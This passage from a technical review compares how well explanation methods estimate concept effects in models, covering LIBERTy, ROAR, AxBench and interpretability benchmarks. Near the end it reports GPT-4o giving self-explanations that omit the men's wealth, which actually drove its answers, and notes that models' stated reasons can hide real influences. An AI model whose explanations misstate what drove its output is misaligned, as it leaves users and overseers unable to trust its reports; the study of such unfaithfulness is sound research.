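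Generated edits estimate concept effects with much lower errors than sampling when the references are human edits of restaurant reviews. But in 2026, Toker and colleagues found that sampling had lower errors on data with a known generating process.

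## Results on data with a known generating process

Researchers who generate their own data can change one concept and run the generating process again, which gives them the true counterfactual instead of an editor's approximation. Goyal and colleagues did this with images in 2019, and Toker and colleagues did it with long texts in 2026, in a benchmark called LIBERTy. Explainers rank differently on LIBERTy than on restaurant reviews.

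### Images with planted correlations

Besides the coloured bars described earlier, Goyal and colleagues built two datasets in which they controlled how strongly a concept correlated with the class. In the first, each handwritten digit had its own typical colour. In the second, they pasted the same object in the same place on photographs of bathrooms and showers, for instance on 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers. They chose these classes because classifiers easily confuse them. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the network did not use the object and the true effect was zero.

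To measure the true effect, they made a twin of each test image that differed only in the concept, ran the classifier on both and averaged the differences. This is impossible for ordinary photographs, so they also trained a conditional variational autoencoder to imitate the generating process. Its encoder compresses an image into a short vector $z$, and its decoder draws an image from $z$, the class label and the concept label. They used it in two ways:

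- The decoder-only estimate picks a random $z$, draws it with and without the concept, and compares the classifier's outputs on the two drawings.
- The encoder-decoder estimate compresses a real image, redraws it with the opposite concept value, and compares the output on the real image with the output on the drawing. Unlike the decoder-only version, it can explain a particular image.

The percentages in the table are the shares of the two classes that have the concept.

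| | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder-decoder | CONEXP | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bars, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bars, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red bars, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
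| Pasted object, 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

CONEXP, which compares average outputs without intervention, overestimated the effect every time, by 0.10 to 0.50. On the coloured digits, its estimates were 1.6 to 2.1 times the true effect. TCAV's score is the share of inputs with a positive slope, which is not in the same units as the true effect, so its larger apparent error can't be compared directly with CONEXP's.

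The decoder-only estimates of average effects were within about 0.06 of the truth. When the generative model started from individual images, its encoder-decoder estimates were much less accurate, and on the pasted objects their average error (0.20) was larger than CONEXP's (0.15). One possible reason is that $z$ retains part of the original concept, so changing the label only partly changes the drawing.

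Goyal and colleagues also warn that their autoencoder can learn the confounding, for example by drawing cars when given the label for bicycles. They suggest checking that a meaningless label has no effect (they measured 0.003 on the digits) and that the class label itself has a large one (0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2). These checks can expose a bad generator, but they don't prove that the estimates are right.

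The true effect of blonde hair is unknown for real photographs of celebrities, so the reference estimate came from StarGAN, another image generator. In the most biased dataset, the estimated effect was 0.52 with StarGAN, 0.51 or 0.59 with the autoencoder, depending on the version, and 0.75 with CONEXP. Agreement between two generators is weaker evidence than a comparison with true counterfactual images.

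A later study, *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, extends the idea to gradual changes. One of its networks learned to tell cats from dogs using only dark cats and light dogs. It was 94% accurate on similar pictures but 46% accurate when the colours were reversed, so it relied on fur colour. When an image editor darkened the fur of light cats step by step, this network's output changed 2.5 times as fast as that of a network trained on both colours. Gradual edits can also reveal a response that rises and then falls, which a comparison of two values could miss.

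### How LIBERTy produces a counterfactual text

LIBERTy starts from a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that compute each concept from its causes and a random term. One of its datasets consists of simulated interviews with nurses. Gender, age and race are random draws, and the nurse's department depends on gender and race:

$$D = \mathrm{round}(0.4 + 0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + u),$$

where $u$ is a normally distributed random term with an average of 0.2. Values below 0 or above 3 move to the nearest end of the range. $G$ is 0 for women and 1 for men, and $R$ is a code for race from 0 to 3. A $D$ of 1 means intensive care and a $D$ of 2 means psychiatry.

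Toker and colleagues print the interview of James, a Black nurse in psychiatry, together with its counterfactual for a change of gender. His race has the code 0. If his random term was 0.7, the sum is $0.4 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.7 = 1.6$, which rounds to 2. The counterfactual then takes three steps:

1. Keep all the random terms that produced the original.
2. Set gender to female.
3. Recompute everything that depends on gender. The sum for the department is now 1.1, which rounds to 1, so the nurse works in intensive care.

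The department also affects the risk of violence, whose formula contains the term $0.5\,(G + D)$. Before rounding, the change in gender therefore lowers the risk by 0.5 directly and by another 0.5 through the department. LIBERTy's reference effects are total effects, which include both parts.

GPT-4o then writes the text from the concept values, without seeing the equations. It also receives a persona (a few informal facts about the person) and a template for the text's structure. Gemini 1.5 Pro writes both, and they stay the same in the counterfactual. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next token. Toker and colleagues argue that random sampling would add noise that nobody can record or hold fixed, and would often produce a completely different story. The personas and templates add some variety, because at temperature zero the same concept values would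 otherwise always produce the same generic text.

Temperatures above zero are also defensible. According to *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), any output that a language model might have produced for the changed prompt is a valid counterfactual. In that view, one input has many counterfactuals, and a researcher can estimate their distribution by running the model repeatedly. Toker and colleagues mention averaging over several counterfactuals as an alternative to their approach.

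Other details of the story can also change when the persona and template are fixed. James says he trained as a registered nurse before choosing a more junior licence. His female counterpart says she trained for the junior licence from the start so she could begin work sooner, even though the licence is the same in both sets of concept values. In a printed pair of CVs, raising an applicant's socioeconomic status from low to medium added claims about leading teams and increasing client engagement. Because a small change in the prompt can alter the wording throughout, the reference effect of a concept includes some incidental changes that no explainer could predict from the concepts.

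To check the texts, 13 people rated 349 individual texts and 312 pairs. On a five-point scale, the texts averaged 4.79 for coherence and 4.85 for fluency, and the counterfactuals scored 4.44 for plausibility. The raters could find 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the CVs. A change that GPT-4o fails to express can't affect the explained model, so some of the CV references probably understate the concept's effect.

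### Datasets, models and explainers

The texts average between 311 and 351 words, much longer than the restaurant reviews.

| Dataset | Text | Classes | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | Seven, including gender, department and seniority | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms: absent, mild or strong | 932 |
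| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | Eight, including race, education and work experience | 998 |

In the disease dataset, the class causes the concepts, as when influenza causes fever. Removing the fever from a post therefore leaves the disease unchanged, but it can still change a model's prediction.

There are five explained models. DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 learned each task from generated texts, with accuracies between 49% and 74%. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o received only instructions, so GPT-4o is one of the explained models as well as the writer of the texts. The eight explainers are:

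- *Generation*: Gemini 1.5 Pro edits the text.
- *Sampling (Approx)*: It looks for texts with the new concept value whose other predicted labels all match the input's, and allows one mismatch if there is no exact match.
- *Concept-vector matching*: This new method compares the classifiers' probabilities for all concept values instead of their final labels, so a near match still counts.
- *Three kinds of text matching*: They search for similar texts using a sentence encoder, an untuned DeBERTa, or a DeBERTa trained to predict the class.
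- *LEACE*: It erases a concept from the representation.
- *ConceptSHAP*: It uses TCAV's concept directions and gives only global scores.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does in one step what INLP does in a loop. Let $h$ be the representation, $\bar{h}$ its average and $W$ a matrix that rescales the representations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the rescaled space, $P$ is the projection onto the directions that correlate with the concept. The erased representation is

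$$r(h) = h - W^{-1} P\, W\,(h - \bar{h}).$$

After LEACE erases a concept, no linear classifier can predict that concept better than a constant guess, and the representation changes as little as possible. But like INLP, LEACE also removes some information about any concept correlated with the erased one.

### The order-faithfulness score

LIBERTy's first score is the error, the plain mean of the L2, cosine and NormDiff distances. The second measures order-faithfulness as the share of pairs that an explainer ranks correctly. For $m$ concepts with true importances $g_i$ and estimates $s_i$, it is

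$$\mathrm{OF} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(s_i - s_j) = \mathrm{sign}(g_i - g_j)\big].$$

The local version compares concept changes within each text and averages over texts. For the global version, a concept's true importance is the absolute value of its CaCE, summed over classes and averaged over possible changes.

Guessing gives an expected score of 0.5 if there are no ties, so a score of 0.69 is less impressive than it may look. With seven concepts there are only 21 pairs, so the score of a random ranking has a standard deviation of 0.16. Sometimes the values being ranked are also nearly equal. On the nurse interviews, Llama's average response was between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts, and most explainers ranked them little better than chance.

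Some local scores are far below 0.5, such as Generation's 0.10 for Llama on the disease posts. Ties are a more likely explanation than a wrong ranking, because reversing a ranking that was simply wrong would give 0.90. If two edits leave the model's output unchanged, their estimated effects are equal, and the formula gives no credit unless the true effects are equal too. The chance level for an explainer that produces such ties can therefore be well below 0.5.

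Biased estimates can still get a good order score. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in its setup for time-series models, approximate counterfactuals preserve the order of two effects if their average error is less than half the gap between the effects. If the true effects are 0.5 and 0.3, for example, each average counterfactual output can be off by almost 0.1 without reversing the order.

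### What LIBERTy found

The table gives averages over the datasets and models. Lower is better for the error, and higher is better for the order scores.

| | Error | Local order | Global order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, DeBERTa trained on the task | **0.34** | **0.74** | **0.84** |
| Concept-vector matching | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sampling (Approx) | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
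| Matching, untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Generation | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LEACE (disease posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP | – | – | 0.41 |

On the restaurant reviews, generated edits had about half the error of sampling, and matching with an encoder trained on star ratings did worse than sampling. Both results are reversed on these datasets. Matching does better than sampling, and sampling has a lower error than generation in 13 of the 15 combinations of dataset and explained model. The two exceptions are Llama and GPT-4o on the CVs. For GPT-4o, generation has the lowest error of any method, at 0.43 compared with 0.58 for sampling. Sampling has a higher local order score than generation in all 15 combinations.

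Toker and colleagues didn't include an explainer that always answers "no effect", but we can roughly estimate its error from their results. On the disease posts, changing a symptom moved the class probabilities by an average total of about 0.49, which corresponds to a vector length of 0.30 to 0.35. If we count the cosine distance of a zero estimate as 1, the "no effect" answer has an error of about 0.55. Generation (0.67) and LEACE (0.65) are both worse, and sampling (0.48) is only slightly better.

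However, LEACE's result is weak evidence of how well the method works. Erasure corresponds only to changes to "absent", which are two of the six possible changes for each symptom. The paper also describes fitting the eraser to the network's last layer but applying it to the embedding layer. If the code does this, the eraser removes directions that have no particular connection to the concept.

The global rankings matter most for audits. For GPT-4o on the CVs, the three concepts with the largest true effects were work experience, education and race. An auditor using matching with the trained encoder would have put age in the top three instead of race, and one using generation would have put socioeconomic status there.

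In LIBERTy, a model can show a large effect of race without responding to the mention of race. The equations for the CVs make education depend on race, so a model that ignored race but rewarded degrees would still show a total effect of race. Toker and colleagues report that models without task training respond less to demographic concepts, which they attribute to training against bias. The numbers only partly support this. On the nurse interviews, GPT-4o responded more strongly to race (0.72) than any other model, and Llama responded weakly to everything, including the department.

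### Why generated edits fell behind

Toker and colleagues argue that the earlier restaurant benchmark measures how well an explainer imitates human editing, not whether it recovers the causal effect, because people wrote its reference counterfactuals. A crowdworker given a review and a goal changes as few words as possible, and so does a language model. Structural counterfactuals come from the process that generated the data, so an explainer doesn't score better for resembling a human editor.

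Their criticism is strongest when concepts affect each other. Someone who edits the interview with James, a nurse, to make him a woman would probably leave the nurse in psychiatry, although the equations imply a move to intensive care. But the restaurant graph has no arrows between the concepts, so the intervention requires changing only the service. The human-written references can still exaggerate that change or share patterns with a language model's writing, but they represent the right intervention.

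Mediators also can't explain most of the reversal. They should give generation an advantage, because its prompt allows Gemini to change them. Sampling holds them fixed, so for James it searches for a female psychiatric nurse and misses the part of the effect that runs through the department. Gemini has to guess how much the mediators change, which could add error. But generation's error exceeds sampling's by 0.19 on the disease dataset, where only two of the seven symptoms affect another symptom, and by 0.06 on each of the other two datasets.

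The choice of prompt seems to have made little difference. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CVs, but not on the disease posts, and chose the one that names both confounders and mediators, calling it the best. In their results, however, a prompt labelled "Fix All" has a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a higher order score (0.58 against 0.54). That prompt's printed wording allows the other concepts to change, which contradicts its name, so the labels may be mixed up. Sampling's error for the same three models is 0.40, lower than either prompt's.

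Several features of the benchmark favour matching, including averaging. Sampling and the other matching methods average over the three best texts, but Toker and colleagues describe no averaging for generation. On the restaurant reviews, increasing the number of draws from one to ten lowered sampling's error from 0.58 to 0.49, and three draws should bring most of that gain. Averaging could account for a good part of the 0.10 gap in error between sampling and generation, though probably not for the whole gap in the order score.

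GPT-4o's incidental changes also affect how edits compare with matches, because an edit keeps the input's peculiarities, which helps only if the reference keeps them too. Suppose the model's outputs have variance $s^2$ among texts with the same concepts, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the deviations of a text and its counterfactual. By the earlier formulas, a perfect edit that carries over the input's deviation has an expected squared error of $2s^2(1-\rho)$, and the average of three ideal matches has $\tfrac{4}{3}s^2$. The edit therefore has the lower expected error only if $\rho$ exceeds one third. It may be lower than that when GPT-4o rewrites the whole text.

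Another advantage is that GPT-4o generated both the pool and the references, whereas Gemini generated the edits. The explained models may respond to stylistic differences between GPT-4o's and Gemini's text. LIBERTy's generation method also lacks the second rewrite that *RATE* uses to cancel unwanted changes. Generation did well in the earlier benchmark on tweets, where the edits and the references came from two models by the same company. Using GPT-4o to generate the edits in LIBERTy would show how much the choice of editing model affects the results.

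Toker and colleagues see the shared origin of the pool and the references as a reason to trust matching, because the matched texts follow the real generating process. This is fair if a user has a pool of real texts from the population of interest. But LIBERTy has no hidden confounders, and real data often do. Apart from the labelled concepts, GPT-4o receives only a persona and a template, and neither depends on the concepts. A hidden trait, such as the cheerfulness that leads a diner to praise both the waiter and the food, would bias matching but not necessarily an edit.

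However, the pool has only 500 texts, while the concepts allow 3,456 combinations in the nurse and CV datasets and 2,187 in the disease dataset. Exact matches must often be missing, even though some combinations are much more common than others. Mistaken labels add to the problem. The concept classifier for the disease posts is 90% accurate, so if its errors are independent, it would get all seven symptoms right in about 48% of posts. This may be why concept-vector matching, which can use close matches, has its clearest advantage over sampling on the disease dataset (0.44 against 0.48).

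### Why the trained encoder came first

The winning method uses a DeBERTa that learned to predict the class. Toker and colleagues suggest that this training makes the encoder's neighbourhoods more meaningful for the task. But the encoder also resembles some of the explained models, one of which is a DeBERTa trained on the same task. Averaged over the three datasets, its lead over sampling is largest for that model:

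| Explained model | Sampling | Matching, trained DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained on the task | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-2.5, trained on the task | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| T5, trained on the task | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1, instructions only | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

For the three trained models, the method has the lowest error in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For Llama and GPT-4o, it has the lowest error in two of six combinations and ties for the lowest in one more. The method's overall lead of 0.11 over sampling therefore overstates its advantage for explaining large general-purpose models.

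The DeBERTa result is also hard to reconcile with how the method works. As on the restaurant reviews, an encoder trained to predict the class should favour texts with the same prediction as the input, which would push the estimated effect towards zero.

On the nurse interviews, the effects on DeBERTa have an average length of at least 0.42. If the matched texts had the same outputs as the inputs, the L2 and NormDiff errors would each be at least that large, and the combined error would be at least 0.28 even if the directions were perfect. The published error is 0.11, so the matches must have outputs close to those of the true counterfactuals, although it is not obvious how the encoder's training would make this happen. A search that started from the counterfactual text would produce scores like this, but the paper describes a search that starts from the original. Publishing some of the matched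 texts would help to explain the low error.

### Methods left out and later benchmarks

LIBERTy leaves open how sampling compares with some of the competing methods from 2022. Toker and colleagues chose methods that had done well on the restaurant reviews and had usable code, but they didn't run S-Learner, whose results on those reviews were nearly the same as sampling's. They also left out CONEXP, INLP, CausaLM and the causal proxy models, and used TCAV only to provide directions for ConceptSHAP. Of the newer methods, they left out the matching encoder that Gat and colleagues trained on generated counterfactuals.

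No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with these methods or with different edits. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, which shares two authors with LIBERTy, reuses the disease posts to study which concepts a language model perceives in a text and how they lead to its prediction. Three language models used similar concepts on structured synthetic data but different ones on natural texts such as film reviews. If the same is true of other models, a ranking of explainers on generated posts may not hold for real ones.

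Other benchmarks from 2026 vary conditions that LIBERTy keeps fixed. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) presents a data generator for concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts first and then use them to predict the outcome. Researchers can choose the concepts and control label quality, so they can tell whether a failure comes from the model or the data. A similar control in LIBERTy would show how quickly sampling-based estimates get worse as the quality of their labels falls.

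*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises many synthetic benchmarks for tabular data because they define the correct explanation from the data, regardless of what the model learned. LIBERTy avoids this mistake by running the explained model on both texts of each pair. A concept's effect in the data can differ greatly from its effect on the model. In the equations for the CVs, volunteering has a true effect of 0.59 on the applicant's quality, but its effect on T5 was only 0.07.

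## Simple baselines in other tests of explanation methods

Simple baselines have also done well in tests of other kinds of explanation, such as pixel rankings and methods that steer a model's output. The results depend heavily on what the test measures, and some specialised methods clearly beat the baselines.

### Removing the important pixels

Attribution methods score each pixel of an image by its importance to a prediction. Hooker and colleagues proposed a test of these scores, ROAR (remove and retrain), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures how much accuracy falls. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall more than it does when pixels are removed at random.

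Without retraining, accuracy might fall just because the network had never seen damaged images. But the retrained network is not the one being explained. If two patches of an image carry the same information, the original network may rely on one patch and the retrained network can use the other. Accuracy then stays high even though the ranking was right.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up a network's gradients between a blank image and the real one, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. GradCAM, which highlights broad regions, did much better. Smoothing the scores of a third method raised its performance to about GradCAM's level, so ROAR seems to favour rankings that remove whole regions.

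*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) reports that three gradient-based methods, including Integrated Gradients, did worse than a random ranking of pixels under ROAR. When the researchers removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, Integrated Gradients beat both the random ranking and the other two methods. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that in related tests without retraining, the ranking of methods also depends on what replaces the removed pixels, such as noise or a plausible reconstruction.

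### Detecting and steering concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to rebuild a model's internal representation from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. It finds these features without labelled examples, and a language model then describes each one in words. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks. In the detection task, a method has to distinguish texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. In the steering task, it has to make a model mention a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions.

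The explained models were versions of Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the 500 concepts for each tested layer came from the descriptions of SAE features. One baseline for steering is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Another is difference-in-means, which uses the direction

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+}\phi(x) - \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-}\phi(x),$$

where $D_+$ holds texts with the concept, $D_-$ holds texts without it and $\phi(x)$ is the internal representation. This is the CONEXP formula, applied to representations instead of outputs. To steer the model, the method adds a multiple of $v$ to its representation.

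The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | **0.894** |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
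| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | **0.942** | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small set of additional weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks. Among the methods that act on representations, only ReFT-r1 performed close to fine-tuning.

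The harmonic mean is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, and otherwise it is at least 1. An average of 0.165 therefore means that at least 83% of the answers steered with SAEs were rated zero on at least one criterion.

The detection results are harder to interpret. Simple word counts scored 0.914, so most of the concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the difference between the averages can include the writing model's style as a confounder, a problem CONEXP also has. Learning that style helps less on the test set, because it also contains difficult texts by GPT-4o-mini that use related words in another sense.

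The SAEs were at a disadvantage because most of the competing methods learned from 144 labelled texts per concept. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that poor automatic descriptions of the features partly explain the SAEs' low scores.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by matching SAE features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange forums. On several forums, the chosen features steered the 9-billion-parameter model about as well as the original LoRA baseline, but overall they did less well than prompting. This shows that some SAE features are good for steering. But the comparison favours SAEs, because the researchers filtered for features likely to steer well and then kept only the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag. AxBench fixes the concepts in advance, so a method also has to handle concepts that no feature represents well.

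The LoRA baseline may also have been weak. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a LoRA score of 0.914 on the smaller Gemma model, compared with about 0.64 in the original study, where prompting scored 0.70 and 0.73 on the same model. The researchers used the benchmark's judge and chose among four learning rates, but other details of the set-ups may differ.

Prompting no longer has the best score either. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents a method that learns to imitate the changes a prompt makes inside the model. The method scored higher than prompting on one layer of each Gemma model. On the smaller model, the method's answers expressed the concept more clearly but were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

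A different baseline measures how much an SAE's training contributes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network keeps its random starting values. These versions scored only 3% to 8% lower when a classifier could use five features at once to recognise a concept. Good detection with SAE features is therefore weak evidence that training found the model's own concepts.

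### Locating variables inside a network

Specialised methods have a clearer lead in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which tests claims about where a model stores and processes information. One of its two tracks tests how well methods find the part of a representation that holds a given variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

The test is an interchange intervention, the same operation used to train the hidden-state causal proxy models. Suppose a method identifies part of the model's internal state as the carry in addition. The benchmark runs the model on 17 + 25, but overwrites that part with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If the method is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the expected answer.

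The simple baseline copies the entire representation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions along which swaps produce the expected outputs on training examples. The other methods start from existing units (neurons, SAE features or principal components) and learn which of them to copy. The table shows scores for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

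| | Answer letter | Position of the answer | Country of a city | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Selected SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Selected principal components | 65 (99) | 53 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Entire representation | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

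SAE features did no better than plain neurons, which is consistent with their weak results in AxBench. DAS did best overall, but its improvement over the simple baseline of copying everything depended on the variable. For the letter of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, the baseline matched or beat DAS at the best layer in all five combinations of model and dataset. For the position of that answer among the choices, DAS did better in all five. The position test requires a method to move the position without moving the letter, and the baseline can't do this because it copies both.

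The city test has a similar requirement. Half of its swaps should change the answer and half should not, so copying everything scores around 50%. No method did well on the carry, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not have a carry variable.

In a later competition, two extensions of DAS raised the Llama score for a city's country from 58% to 70%. Both pass the representation through a non-linear function during training. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, warn that such flexible methods can find variables the model doesn't contain, because the method itself may learn to compute them. One extension is simpler than the other and did about as well, so extra flexibility doesn't fully explain the gain.

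DAS also benefits from training on the benchmark's own measure of success, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out for current methods in general. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows how this can mislead on CausalGym, an earlier benchmark that scores methods by how strongly their interventions change a model's output. Intervening on the small part of the representation that DAS selects had a median of two to three times the effect of replacing the whole representation. An effect that large can't be what this part normally contributes, and the researchers attribute it to the DAS training objective, which rewards larger effects. At seven of the nine model sizes, DAS was no more selective than replacing the whole representation.

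The problem should be smaller in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which gives no extra credit for an effect larger than needed to produce the expected answer. Still, an exaggerated effect could turn some failed swaps into successes.

The benchmark's other track tests methods for finding circuits, the components and connections that a model needs for a task. It uses a random circuit as its control, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise advises comparing any proposed circuit with random components of the same size. Random circuits scored about 0.7, where 0 means that the circuit behaves exactly like the full model. A method based on Integrated Gradients scored between 0.00 and 0.22, depending on the task and model.

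Mueller and colleagues also trained a small network with a known circuit. Integrated Gradients methods scored 0.71 and 0.81 at ranking the true connections, where 0.5 is chance. Directly measuring the effect of removing each connection scored only 0.28, even though the gradient methods approximate this measurement. The exact measurement is slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples, which may have lowered its score. It also tests connections one at a time, so it misses the effects of removing several together.

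### Why a ranking on one task does not carry over

Integrated Gradients did worse than random under ROAR and scored 0.43, below chance, on concept detection in AxBench. But the best method for finding circuits is based on it, so any one of these results alone would be misleading.

Detection and steering can require different directions even for the same concept in the same model. Suppose a representation has two numbers. Good service adds 1 to the first, and random noise shifts both by the same amount. The best classifier uses the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first and so cancels the noise. But service changes only the first number, so the right direction for steering is (1, 0), which is also the difference between the average representations with and without good service. Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second number, which is unrelated to service.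 This may be why the linear probe matched difference-in-means on detection but scored less than half as high on steering.

Estimating a concept's effect is a third task, because it requires the size of the effect as well as its direction. AxBench tries several steering strengths for each concept and keeps the best, so a method doesn't have to estimate how large a realistic change would be. CausalGym gives higher scores to exaggerated effects, whereas an explainer tested on the restaurant reviews loses accuracy if its estimate is too large.

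Neither the 2022 comparison nor LIBERTy included SAEs, and we can't infer from their poor steering scores how they would have done. The sampling baseline can't steer a model or locate a variable, because it only compares outputs.

### Testing what models say about themselves

A language model can also explain its own answers with almost no extra computation. *Walk the Talk?* tests such explanations by editing concepts in the question. It measures how far each edit shifts the model's distribution of answers and how often the model's explanations cite the edited concept. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measurements across concepts.

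One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping at a bake sale, and asks who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined. These are its results:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

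When the researchers removed the men's wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. They think safety training makes the model avoid choosing when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this. The plain correlation for the three concepts is −0.5, but the published score is −0.34 because the method pools information across questions.

On 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so the ranking isn't reliable. A model can also score high despite a serious omission in its explanations. On the bake sale question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although only 2% of its explanations cited wealth, which had an effect of 0.28.

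*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested whether seven open models could rewrite an input so that their own answer would change to a given target. Each model then answered its rewritten version. Llama-3.3 with 70 billion parameters gave the target answer for 94% of film reviews, 67% of questions about a person's income and 13% of maths problems.

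The low maths score doesn't necessarily show poor self-knowledge. In one example, a Llama model had to revise a problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to its new problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Writing a problem with a given solution is difficult whether or not a model understands its own behaviour.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) stresses that the final answer also has to come from a fresh conversation. Mistral Small's success rate on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86% when the earlier conversation was still visible, presumably because that conversation showed which answer the model was supposed to give.

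In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results for ordinary prompts, the larger model of each family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and worse in five, although they write that smaller models tend to succeed more often. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models and found that each doubling in size raised the success rate by 12 percentage points. They also asked models to name the reasons for an answer before editing the text. The edits then agreed better with the passages that people consider important but changed the model's answer less often, so judging explanations by how sensible they look would have favoured the worse prompt.

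Neither study compares a model's edits with those of another model. Turning a positive film review into a negative one would change the answer of almost any competent classifier, so success on film reviews requires little self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind. Other models predict how the explained model will answer related questions, with and without its explanation, and the score is the gain in accuracy:

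$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with explanation}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without explanation}}.$$

The study found that the explanations do help, so they contain information that the other models couldn't get from the question and answer alone.
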